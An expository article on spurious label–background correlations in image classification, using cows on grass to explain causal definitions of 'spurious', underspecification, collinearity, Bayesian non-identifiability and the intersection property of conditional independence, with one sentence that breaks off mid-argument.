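# Spurious correlation between labels and background: when training data cannot show what causes the label

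## Objects, settings and labels in image datasets

In image classification, a spurious correlation between label and background arises because certain objects often appear in certain surroundings. Most photographs of cows, for example, show grass. A program trained on them can identify a cow by the animal's shape or by the grass around it, and on similar photographs both methods give nearly the same answers. They can give different answers for a photograph of a cow on a beach. If every cow in the data stands on grass and no other animal does, more photographs from the same source cannot show whether the label depends on the animal's shape or the grass.

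To train a supervised classifier, someone collects images, gives each one a label from a fixed list, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then counts the model's errors on test data, which are images that were not in the training data. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes this as the canonical way to evaluate a model. It assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, which developers usually ensure by shuffling one collection and splitting it in two. Cows then stand on grass about as often in the test images as in the training images, so a classifier that uses the grass to identify cows scores well.

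Shuffling also discards useful information, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with handwriting. The NIST collection of handwritten characters came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark of handwritten digits, shuffled the data so that training and test images had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it removed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

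The object in an image is the thing the label should name, and the setting, also called the background or context, is whatever surrounds it. An image that breaks the usual pairing of object and setting, such as a cow on a beach, is a conflicting image. Where the object ends and the setting begins depends partly on the list of labels. Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph from ImageNet, a widely used image collection, in which a person poses with a freshly caught tench. The 1,000 classes include the fish but not "angler" or "person", so the person counts as background.

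### The cow on the beach

The cow example comes from a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a paper about wildlife cameras by Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018). They showed three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, and printed the five tags with the highest confidence.

| Photograph | Top five tags, with confidence |
|---|---|
| Cow on a pasture | Cow, pasture and grass (0.99 each); no person and mammal (0.98 each) |
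| Cow at the seaside, first photograph | No person (0.99); water (0.98); beach, outdoors and seashore (0.97 each) |
| Cow at the seaside, second photograph | No person (0.97); mammal (0.96); water, beach and two (0.94 each) |

The service identified the cow in the pasture picture. For one of the seaside pictures it returned "mammal" but not "cow", and for the other it listed no animal. These results are suggestive, but they are an illustration and hardly an experiment, and the paper itself introduces the weakness with the word "anecdotally". Photographs of different scenes differ in many ways besides the background, and since the list has only five tags, "cow" could have been the sixth.

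Later papers have turned this figure into an experiment that Beery and her colleagues never ran. They trained classifiers on camera-trap images from the American Southwest, where the animals are coyotes and bobcats. Yet Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write that Beery's team trained a convolutional neural network to tell camels from cows and found that it relied on the colour of the background. Bell and Wang, in an otherwise careful study of how researchers use the word "spurious", credit the same experiment to the same paper.

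The camels come from Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduce them "as a thought experiment". Most of the cows are pictured in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts because of selection bias, meaning that the way the pictures were gathered favoured some over others. The imagined network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to minimise its training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. The confusion is easy to understand, since Arjovsky and colleagues cite the 2018 paper in the sentence that introduces the two animals and write the rest like a laboratory report, including the researchers' bewilderment.

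Other papers of the period were more careful. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) introduces the story of the cow and the camel with "Suppose", presenting it as hypothetical. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) describes its version as "in the spirit of" both earlier papers, and simulates it with lists of random numbers instead of images. Some of the numbers represent the animal and the rest represent the background. The simulation multiplies the animal's numbers by 0.01 and the background's by 1, so the background is the stronger signal by design. The cow and the camel are a good illustration of how a classifier could go wrong, but they are not evidence of how often classifiers do.

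### How objects and settings come to occur together

Objects and settings occur together in images partly because they occur together in the world. Cows, for example, are often on grass because they graze there. The pattern appears even in images from camera traps, which stay in one place and fire automatically when something warm or moving passes. Beery and colleagues studied 57,868 of these images from 20 locations, and each location had its own mix of species. The rocks and bushes in front of a camera therefore help predict which animal is there.

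Such associations can also reverse. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who photographs two groups of species in the summer, each in its own region. By winter the groups have migrated to each other's regions, so the background that indicated one group in summer now indicates the other.

Beery and colleagues note that photographers also prefer subjects that are well lit, in focus and in the middle of the frame. A cow in a meadow meets all three preferences. A large collection averages out the styles of individual photographers, but not the habits that most of them share.

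A dataset also depends on which images are kept after they are collected. Torralba and Efros (2011) observed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that some datasets that began as attempts to represent the visual world had become closed worlds. Automatic filtering is a newer way for this to happen. Lynch and colleagues built their collection of 152,064 dog pictures with a text-to-image model, used a second model to caption each picture, and kept only those whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". They introduced a spurious correlation deliberately. In one of their training sets, 97 per cent of the pictures of each breed share one background and 3 per cent show another. A caption filter could also produce an unintended correlation. If someone had gathered pictures of cows by keeping only those for which ClarifAI listed "cow" among its top five tags, they would have kept the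 pasture photograph and discarded both seaside ones.

### What it means to cause a label

A correlation is enough for prediction as long as conditions stay the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, recall the old finding that the number of storks is correlated with the human birth rate. Counting storks may well improve predictions of the birth rate, but breeding storks would not raise it. Breeding storks would be an intervention, a change that somebody makes to one variable from outside. On a common view of causation, one variable causes another if intervening on the first changes the second.

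The same test works on photographs. Adding grass along the verge in a picture of an empty road does not change the correct label, because there is still no cow, but adding a cow to the original picture does. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski) gives a similar example: pictures of astronauts tend to have space in the background, but a cow pictured against space is still not an astronaut. Although adding grass leaves the correct label unchanged, a classifier's output may change, and if it does, the classifier was relying on the grass.

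Some invented numbers show how far the two quantities can differ. Suppose a collection holds 50 cows and 50 camels, and that 45 of the cows and 5 of the camels stand on grass. Among the 50 pictures with grass, 45 show cows, so

P(cow | grass) = 45/50 = 0.9.

Now put grass behind all 100 animals. Half of them are still cows, so

P(cow | do(grass)) = 50/100 = 0.5,

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set, as opposed to one that somebody has merely observed. Seeing grass raises the probability of a cow from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding grass leaves it where it was.

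Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise with a structural equation model, a list of assignments in which each variable takes its value from its causes and some random noise. For the cows, a simple version has two lines:

setting ← g(object, noise)
label ← f(object)

An intervention replaces one or more of the lines and leaves the others unchanged. If the first line becomes "setting ← grass", the second still runs as before. The rule f is a labelling function, which assigns a label to every combination of features, including those that nobody has photographed. It therefore labels the cow on the beach even when the data contain no beach.

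### Does the image cause the label, or the class the image?

The two-line model leaves out the pixels, and opinions differ about where they belong in it. Schölkopf and colleagues treat recognising a handwritten digit as an anticausal problem, meaning that the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand that produces the image, so the class causes the image. In the concluding dialogue of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one of two fictional students argues that most supervised learning problems are causal instead. The student's reason is that a classifier imitates annotators, who look at an image and then write down a label, so the image causes the label.

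The direction of causation affects which probabilities should stay the same when the data change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a causal mechanism does not change merely because its inputs become more or less frequent. If the image X causes the label Y, then P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, should stay the same when the mix of images changes. For example, an annotator who calls a picture "cow" will call it that whether cows are common or rare in the collection. If the class causes the image, then P(X | Y), the way each class looks, should stay the same, while P(Y | X) shifts with the frequency of the classes.

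Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether "label" means the animal or the annotation. Someone photographs a cow in a field and an annotator then labels the photograph, so the animal comes before the image and the annotation after it. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a case where this matters, an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. That label comes from the biopsy, not from an annotator reading the image. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, finds the same ambiguity in text, where a writer may have had the label in mind or a reader may have added it afterwards. In ordinary photograph collections, people assign labels by looking at the pictures, so the label depends on what the image contains.

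The label a person gives an image need not depend on the object alone. Ahuja and colleagues hold that in most datasets with human labels it does, but they allow an exception for images in which the object is blurred, where annotators may rely on the background. Annotators would be right to do so. According to slides from the Gershman Lab, pastures do not cause cows to appear, but cows often graze in pastures, so a pasture makes a cow more likely. In the invented collection above, if a brown smudge could equally well be a cow or a camel, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is a cow if it stands on grass, and 9 to 1 that it is a camel if it does not. An annotator who reasons this way would choose a different label if someone replaced the grass with sand. For that image, the setting is one of the causes of the label, although it has no influence on which animal was there.

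### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes such a relationship as either coincidental or confounded, meaning that an outside variable influences both variables. Grass and the label "cow" fit this description whenever the label depends only on the animal.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is unstable, meaning that nobody should expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In their example, 80 per cent of the cows in one country's pictures stand in green pastures, compared with 90 per cent in another's. This difference between the two environments (sources of data, each with its own distribution) reveals that the background is a spurious cue. Their training method, invariant risk minimization, uses such differences.

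For Lynch and colleagues, a feature that often accompanies a class without causing it becomes spurious when the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. It becomes harmful when it is enough to produce the label with no object in the picture, as when an empty meadow is labeled "cow". They grant that relying on context is not always harmful, since people do it too.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight: the range of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relationship is steady enough to be useful for prediction. Eisenstein explains why non-causal correlations nevertheless tend to be fragile. A change of domain usually alters only a few parts of a system, and how often things occur together is more likely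 to change than what they are. The correlation between tides and moonlight is an exception to this tendency.

Researchers seldom state which meaning of "spurious" they intend. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12, about 4 per cent, relied on a causal account. Far more dealt with whether a correlation generalises to new data (126 papers) or is relevant to the task (104), while 80 dealt with harm and 53 with whether a human would use the same cue. Harm here has a social or ethical sense that is wider than the one in *Spawrious*. Many papers fall under several of these headings. Some definitions are also loose enough to mislead. Both *Spawrious* and *The Clever Hans Mirage* call spurious features non-predictive of the label, but the problem arises because these features predict it very well in the training data.

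The causal meaning of "spurious" is the most useful starting point for judging a dataset. Whether a correlation is unstable depends on where the classifier will be used, and whether it does harm depends on the classifier. Whether the label "cow" depends on grass is a fact about the labelling, settled before training begins. Recognizing that fact takes knowledge of the domain, and Eisenstein's central argument is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge. People can dismiss the grass because they already know what a cow is, but a learning algorithm that has only the photographs and their labels does not start with that knowledge.

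## Why deterministic co-occurrence hides what causes the label

A minimal example shows what an algorithm can and cannot learn from pictures and labels alone. Let O be 1 if a picture contains a cow and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if it shows grass and 0 otherwise. Every picture in the collection shows either a cow on grass, labeled 1 for "cow", or neither a cow nor grass, labeled 0. No picture shows a cow on a beach (O = 1, S = 0) or an empty meadow (O = 0, S = 1).

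A labelling function assigns one of two labels to each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The pictures determine the labels for two combinations. The other two could each have either label, so 2² = 4 of the functions fit every picture.

| The label is 1 if the picture has | Cow on grass (seen) | Neither (seen) | Cow on a beach (unseen) | Empty meadow (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
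| a cow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at least one of them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Discussions of the problem usually compare the animal with the background, which makes it easy to forget the rules that use "both" or "at least one". Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a collection of cows on grass and camels on sand, and name two classifiers that fit it perfectly, one that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background. They suggest that a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would settle which is right, but this works only if there are no other candidates. If the label is "cow", the picture fits both the animal rule and the rule that answers "cow" whenever there is a cow or grass. Telling those two rules apart requires a labelled picture of a camel on grass.

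The number of labelling rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of classes. With three kinds of object, each always in its own setting, only three of the nine combinations occur. Each of the other six could have any of the three labels, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the data. With ten kinds of object and ten settings, 10⁹⁰ rules fit.

The same structure can arise in text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that all the positive reviews mention ambiance and none of the negative ones do. The paper describes the model as learning to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appears. A rule based on the reviewer's opinion would fit the training set equally well, and only the 4,279 counter-examples in the test set can show which rule the model learned.

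### The likelihood of the four rules

The likelihood of a rule is the probability of the data if that rule is true. Suppose that how often each combination turns up does not depend on the rule. For n pictures and a rule f, the likelihood is then a product with two factors for each picture:

P(data | f) = ∏ P(Oᵢ, Sᵢ) × P(labelᵢ | f(Oᵢ, Sᵢ)).

The first factor does not involve f. The second depends on f only at combinations that occur, where the four rules agree. The four rules therefore have equal likelihoods, however many pictures the collection contains. Random labelling mistakes do not change this. If annotators mislabel 1 picture in 100 and a collection of n pictures contains k mistakes, the labels contribute the factor 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.01ᵏ under all four rules.

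In Bayesian statistics, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of their likelihoods. For any two of the four rules that ratio is 1, so the odds never change. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general version. If the unknown quantities are split into a part that the data inform directly and a remainder that they don't, then the distribution of the remainder given the informed part is the same before and after seeing any dataset.

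Training data can still change beliefs about a cow on a beach, but only up to a point. Suppose someone gives the cow rule a prior probability of 0.6 and divides the other 0.4 equally among the remaining fifteen functions. The probability that a cow on a beach has the label "cow" is then about 0.79. One correctly labelled picture of each kind in the collection eliminates twelve functions and raises that probability to about 0.92. The odds of the cow rule against each of the other three remaining functions stay at 22.5 to 1, so even a million more pictures of the same kinds would not change the probability further.

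Tests of statistical dependence also fail to show which variable causes the label. All the pictures with grass show cows, so among them, knowing whether there is a cow does not improve the prediction of the label. Knowing whether there is grass is equally uninformative among the pictures with cows. An analyst who ran only one of these checks could conclude that the variable held fixed was the cause. The two results can both hold because two of the four combinations of cow and grass have probability zero, which violates positivity. Peters (2018), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence and its Application to Causal Discovery*, works out which densities prevent both results from holding at once.

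### Scores on test images

All four rules score 100 per cent on test images from a random split of the collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues point out that a validation set from that distribution cannot distinguish such predictors either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that developers use validation scores to choose the architecture and the strength of regularisation, so those choices are based on no more information about cows and grass than the training itself. That paper defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on data from another distribution, which is four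 for the cow collection.

A useful test set has to contain the combinations missing from the training data. In *DiagViB-6* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, the 8,748 validation images follow the same distribution as the 43,740 training images, while the 10,000 test images break the training correlations.

Suppose the label depends on the cow, and we test the four rules on 100 images, 25 of each combination. The rules label the following numbers of images correctly.

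| Rule | Cow on grass | Neither | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Grass | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| At least one | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The grass rule has the same overall accuracy as tossing a coin, but it is right on every ordinary picture and wrong on every conflicting one. The "both" and "at least one" rules also match each other in overall accuracy but make different errors. The "both" rule misses every cow away from grass, while the "at least one" rule reports cows in empty meadows. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination a classifier handles worst, is zero for all three wrong rules.

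The totals depend heavily on the mix of test images. With 98 ordinary images and one of each conflicting kind, the scores would be 100, 98, 99 and 99, none of which would alarm many developers.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extend the calculation to features with more than two values. In their training images of simple shapes, colour, shape and size always vary together, so each predicts the label perfectly. They then test the network on images that mix these features. In one example, a small blue triangle has the size that went with label 1, the shape that went with label 2 and the colour that went with label 3, so the network's answer shows which feature it relied on. When the test images cover all combinations evenly and each feature has L values, a classifier that follows one feature perfectly has an accuracy of 1/L on labels that follow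 another. This gives 50 per cent for two values, as with the grass rule, and 33.3 per cent for three.

A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem. The same training photographs could come from a world where the label follows the cow or from one where it follows the grass. The correct labels for conflicting pictures are opposite in the two worlds, so a classifier that gets 90 per cent of them right in one gets 10 per cent right in the other. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) use the same principle to prove a theorem about any learning algorithm that has only images and labels from one training distribution. For each such algorithm, there is a family of related distributions on which some predictor reaches 90 per cent accuracy throughout, but the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one member. Their proof builds two families that share a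 training distribution but have no good predictor in common. This worst-case result means that no algorithm can guarantee success without further knowledge, but it does not establish how often a particular algorithm will fail on ordinary photographs.

### Features that vary by degrees

Most features of a photograph are not simply present or absent. Let O now be a score for how closely the animal resembles a cow, let S be the amount of grass, and suppose that S = g(O) in every picture. The quantity S − g(O) is then zero throughout the data, so adding any multiple of it to a predictor f leaves every prediction on the data unchanged:

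f(O) + α × (S − g(O)), for any number α.

For example, if g(O) = 2O and f(O) = 3O, the predictor with α = 0 is 3O, which uses only the animal. With α = 1 it becomes O + S, and with α = 1.5 it becomes 1.5S, which uses only the grass. A picture in the collection with O = 2 has S = 4, and all three predictors give it a score of 6. If someone removes the grass, so that S = 0, the scores become 6, 2 and 0. Other values of α can give any other score.

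*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses this construction for images in which the other pixels determine the value of one pixel. It applies the construction to the probability of the label and allows α to be any real number, but some values of α would put the probability outside the range from 0 to 1. For an unbounded score, the construction works as written. Any function that is zero wherever there are data could be added instead of S − g(O), however large it is elsewhere.

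### When the co-occurrence is nearly deterministic

Exact co-occurrence is the limiting case of collinearity, a more familiar problem in which the explanatory variables of a regression are highly correlated with one another. Wang and Jordan draw this comparison, which is useful because linear regression has a formula for how uncertainty grows as the correlation becomes exact.

Let the label be a number that follows

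label = a × O + b × S + noise,

where O and S each have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The noise has variance σ². With n pictures, the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimates of a and b is σ² times the inverse of

n × [1, ρ; ρ, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Inverting this matrix gives the same variance for both estimates:

variance = (σ² / n) × 1 / (1 − ρ²).

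The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It arises because the regression can estimate the object's effect only from the part of O that S does not predict, and that part has variance 1 − ρ². The variance of the estimated sum a + b is 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ)), which does not grow as ρ approaches 1. The table uses 1,000 pictures and σ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Variance inflation | Standard error of a and of b | Standard error of a + b | Pictures needed to match 1,000 uncorrelated ones |
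|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | about 5,300 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.03 | about 50,000 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.03 | about 500,000 |

At a correlation of 0.999, a regression on data whose true values are a = 1 and b = 0 could easily return 0.3 and 0.7. It would still predict well on ordinary pictures, because O and S are almost equal there and the prediction depends almost entirely on a + b. At a correlation of exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and no number of pictures is enough to estimate a and b separately.

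If the features are yes-or-no, with a cow in half the pictures, grass in half, and a share c of the pictures conflicting, the correlation ρ is 1 − 2c. Correlations of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to 5 conflicting pictures in 100, in 1,000 and in 10,000. Since 1 − ρ² equals 4c(1 − c), the precision of the estimates depends almost entirely on the number of conflicting pictures, n × c, rather than on the total number, n.

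A Bayesian analysis avoids the division by zero, but the prior persists where the data are uninformative. The blog post *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes collinear data as producing a ridge in the posterior, a direction in which the standard deviation might be 1,000 instead of the 1 or so that reasonable data would give. Normally the posterior narrows as data accumulate. In an example from *The Bayesian Way* by Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), a prior variance of τ² for an unknown mean becomes 1 / (1/τ² + n) after n observations with variance 1. If τ² is 1, then 99 observations reduce the variance to 0.01.

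Suppose a and b have independent normal priors with variance 1, and O and S are identical. Unlimited data determine a + b exactly, but they reduce the variance of each coefficient only from 1 to 0.5, and the variance of a − b stays at 2. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior on all the parameters always makes the analysis possible, but the data are uninformative about some quantities, so their posteriors are the same as their priors.

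### Three ways to end up with the wrong rule

A classifier may come to rely on grass instead of cows when the source of its training pictures never produces one without the other, as in the two-by-two example. The right rule, based on cows, and the wrong one, based on grass, then have the same likelihood, so the pictures provide no evidence for one over the other.

A collection may also contain few or no conflicting pictures because it is too small, even though the source produces them. If 5 pictures in 10,000 are conflicting, a collection of 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none, and it then looks like a collection from a source that never produces them. It takes about 6,000 pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Even a few conflicting pictures can be strong evidence. If annotators mislabel 1 picture in 100, a cow on a beach with the label "cow" multiplies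 the odds of the cow rule against the grass rule by 99, and two such pictures multiply them by 9,801. Neither picture helps to distinguish the cow rule from the rule that either a cow or grass is enough for the label. That requires a picture of an empty meadow.

Finally, a model may learn the wrong rule even when the data contain enough evidence to reject it. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, 100 conflicting ones are overwhelming evidence against the grass rule. Yet the rule is right on the other 99 per cent, and training can end with the model still using it if the remaining errors are hard to remove or the developer is satisfied with the overall accuracy.

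D'Amour and colleagues divide the failures differently, into structural and underspecified ones. They call a failure structural if a predictor that uses the right features cannot achieve the best score on the training distribution. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the images do not show, so the most accurate predictor on those images has to use the ink. In an underspecified failure, a good predictor could score as well as a bad one, but the training distribution contains too little information to single out the good one. They attribute this to a lack of positivity. Because their definition requires only similar scores, it covers collections with no cows on beaches as well as collections in which such cows are too rare to affect the score much.

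### Whether more data or a larger model would help

When the data cannot show which rule is right, more pictures from the same source do not help, as the likelihoods above showed. A larger model does not help either, because even a very small network can represent all four rules in the two-by-two example, and a larger one can represent them with the same perfect fit. A large model already trained on other photographs may well do better, but the improvement comes from cows on beaches in those photographs. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) state in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* that the training set must contain samples in which the correlation does not hold.

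When the sample is too small, more data help, but only as fast as conflicting pictures arrive, and a larger model does not supply them. Waiting for them can be expensive, so a developer may prefer to choose which new pictures to label. A common method is active learning, which often selects the pictures about which the current model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the model has learned a spurious correlation, because its uncertainty estimates then depend on that correlation too. In regions with little data, the model can be wrong and highly confident. For example, a classifier that relies on grass may be highly confident that a picture of a cow on a beach contains no cow, so active learning passes over a picture that would correct it.

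When training ignores conflicting pictures already in the collection, either remedy can work, though a larger model can also make the problem worse. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested this with small networks on artificial points in a plane. The networks had to predict one binary variable, while a second variable that depended on it supplied the spurious cue. They mixed ordinary samples with samples in which they had set the second variable independently. On an easy task, where a straight line separated the classes, standard training was robust until ordinary samples made up about 99 per cent of the data. With a resampling scheme that put the two kinds of sample in separate batches, the networks learned the correct boundary even when independent samples made up only 1 per cent of the data.

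On a harder task, with a more complicated boundary, networks relied less on the spurious cue when they were larger or had more independent samples. When the classes overlapped, so that no rule based on the proper features could avoid all errors, larger networks instead relied on the cue more, especially when independent samples were scarce. A plausible explanation is that the cue reduced the training error on this task, as the ink did for the skin lesions, and that larger networks were better able to exploit it. Points in a plane are very different from photographs, so the 99 per cent should not serve as a threshold for image collections. All the training sets in these experiments also contained some independent samples, so the results on the harder task do not show that larger networks help when conflicting pictures are entirely absent.

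## Conditions on the density that make the cause identifiable

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share a value of the third. In the invented collection of 50 cows and 50 camels, the label "cow" depends on the grass, because seeing grass raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Among the pictures of cows, every one has the label, with or without grass, and among the pictures of camels none does. The label is therefore independent of the setting given the object. With Y for the label, O for the object and S for the setting,

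P(Y | O, S) = P(Y | O) wherever P(O, S) > 0.

The label does change when the setting stays the same and the object varies. Of the 50 pictures with grass, the 45 with cows have the label and the 5 with camels do not. Together, the two results suggest that the animal causes the label.

When every cow stands on grass and no other picture shows grass, the label is independent of each feature given the other, yet it depends on the pair. If half the pictures show a cow, then

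Let Y = 1 mean that an image has the label, O = 1 that it contains the object, and S = 1 that it has a particular background. Suppose that P(Y = 1 | O = 1, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | O = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1) = 1/2. Both the object and the background then predict the label perfectly when present, although only half of all images have it. Because these probabilities are the same for the object and the background, they cannot identify which one causes the label.

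A distribution has the intersection property if, whenever the label is independent of each of two variables given the other, it is also independent of the pair. The distribution of the cow collection does not have this property.

The property rules out this stalemate. If it holds and the label depends on the pair at all, at least one of the conditional independences must fail, and that failure eliminates a candidate. For example, if the label varies with the object among pictures with the same setting, the setting alone cannot explain it. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (Strobl and Visweswaran, 2015) relies on the property to guarantee that each variable has a unique Markov boundary, a set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it and has no unnecessary members. In the cow collection, the label has two such sets, the object alone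 and the setting alone, so a program that selects features by finding a Markov boundary could return either.

### Three conditions, from strictest to weakest

Whether the intersection property holds depends on the support of the two candidate causes, and Peters compares three conditions on that support. The strongest is a strictly positive density, meaning every combination of values has a density above zero. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, describes this as the simplest and most widely known condition, but stronger than necessary. If O is a score for how closely an animal resembles a cow and S is the amount of grass, every score would have to occur with every amount of grass.

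A weaker condition is a continuous density with path-connected support. A set is path-connected if a curve inside it joins any two of its points. For example, the support could be a diagonal band, where more cow-like animals have more grass around them, with some variation. Most combinations of animal and background are missing from this band, but the intersection property still holds.

The weakest condition allows the support to have several separate pieces, as long as steps parallel to the axes link them all. Suppose O and S both run from 0 to 1 in one piece, while in the other O runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and S from 2 to 3. No curve inside the support joins the two pieces, but both contain points with O = 0.75, so a step parallel to the S axis leads from one to the other. Strobl and Visweswaran treat this kind of linking as equivalent to path-connectedness, but the support in this example is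 linked without being path-connected.

For continuous densities, Peters proves that linking is both sufficient and necessary. It is necessary in the sense that if some pieces remain unlinked, the property fails for at least one possible label. The property still holds for some labels, such as one assigned by coin toss, which is independent of the object and the setting. It can fail only for labels that differ between the pieces, as "cow" does.

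Without continuity, the condition would not be enough to identify the cause. For example, a density could be uniform on two squares, one where O and S both run from 0 to 1 and one where both run from 1 to 2. The squares touch at a corner, so a curve can pass from one to the other. But O is above 1 exactly when S is, except with probability zero, so a label that depends on whether O is above 1 would fit S equally well. A continuous density avoids this because, if it is positive at the corner, it is also positive in a small disc around the corner, which contains points where only one of the two variables is above 1.

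### A density with a gap

The mere existence of a density is a much weaker requirement. For two continuous variables, it rules out an exact relation such as S = g(O), which would put all the probability on a curve with no area. (The pixels of real photographs can fail even this requirement, a problem that Wang and Jordan call rank degeneracy.) It might seem that a little random variation in the setting would then be enough to separate it from the object. Peters has a counterexample with two features, A and B, and an outcome X in place of the label:

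A ← a number drawn uniformly from [−2, −1] and [1, 2]
B ← A + noise
X ← f(B) + noise

Both noise terms are uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 and independent of A and of each other. The function f equals 10 when B is above 0.5 and 0 when B is below −0.5. B never falls between −0.5 and 0.5, so f can change as smoothly as one likes there.

Neither feature determines the other's exact value. If A is 1.5, B can be anything from 1.2 to 1.8. But B lies between 0.7 and 2.3 whenever A is positive and between −2.3 and −0.7 whenever A is negative, so the two always have the same sign and f(A) = f(B). Replacing the third line with "X ← f(A) + noise" would therefore leave the probability of every observation unchanged.

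The original model has the causal graph A → B → X, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the altered model has the graph X ← A → B. Interventions have different effects in the two models. If A is 1.5 and someone sets B to −1.5, X falls from about 10 to about 0 in the original model but stays at about 10 in the altered one. Observational data cannot distinguish the models, because once either A or B is known, the other does not help to predict X. Knowing A alone does help, since X is near 10 in every case where A is positive but in only half of all cases. Peters knew of no method that could recover the right graph from such data. The gap would remain if the uniform distributions were replaced by continuous densities that tapered to zero at the edges.

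A linear regression would still produce an answer. The correlation between A and B is about 0.994, so the variance inflation factor is about 79, which is large but finite. With enough data, the estimated coefficients settle at about 3.2 for A and 0 for B, whichever graph is true. This result depends on the assumption of a straight line, since the data cannot show which variable is the cause. If B is the cause, the regression is wrong, and collecting more data only makes its standard errors smaller.

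### The proof as a walk along the support

The proof that linked support is sufficient follows the distribution of the label from one point of the support to the next. Suppose both conditional independences hold. At every point (a, b) with positive density,

p(x | a) = p(x | a, b) = p(x | b).

Now take a horizontal step from (a₁, b) to (a₂, b), where both points have positive density. Applying the equation at each end gives

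p(x | a₁) = p(x | b) = p(x | a₂),

so the distribution of X is the same at both points. A vertical step works in the same way with a fixed. Such a step may jump across a gap, because the argument uses only the points at its two ends. If a series of these steps can reach the whole support, X has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of A and B together.

A staircase of small horizontal and vertical steps can replace a curved path. Because the density is continuous, every point on the path has a small ball around it in which the density is positive. A finite number of these balls covers the path, and the steps can stay within the overlapping balls.

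If the support falls into groups of pieces that no such steps connect, then either A or B alone is enough to determine which group a case belongs to. Peters completes the proof by setting X to 10 in one group and 0 elsewhere, plus a little noise. Both conditional independences then hold, but X depends on A and B. The collection of cows on grass has this structure, with the label "cow" in place of 10. Going from a picture with a cow and grass to a picture with neither changes both features at once, so it cannot show whether the label depends on the cow or the grass.

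### Tables of objects and settings

When features are discrete, the support is the set of non-empty cells in a table. Wilson (2013), in *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability*, shows the condition with a chess rook: the intersection property holds if the rook can get from any non-empty cell to any other while stopping only on non-empty cells. Boege states the same condition using a graph with a point for each object and each setting, and a line joining an object to a setting whenever the two occur together. The graph must be connected.

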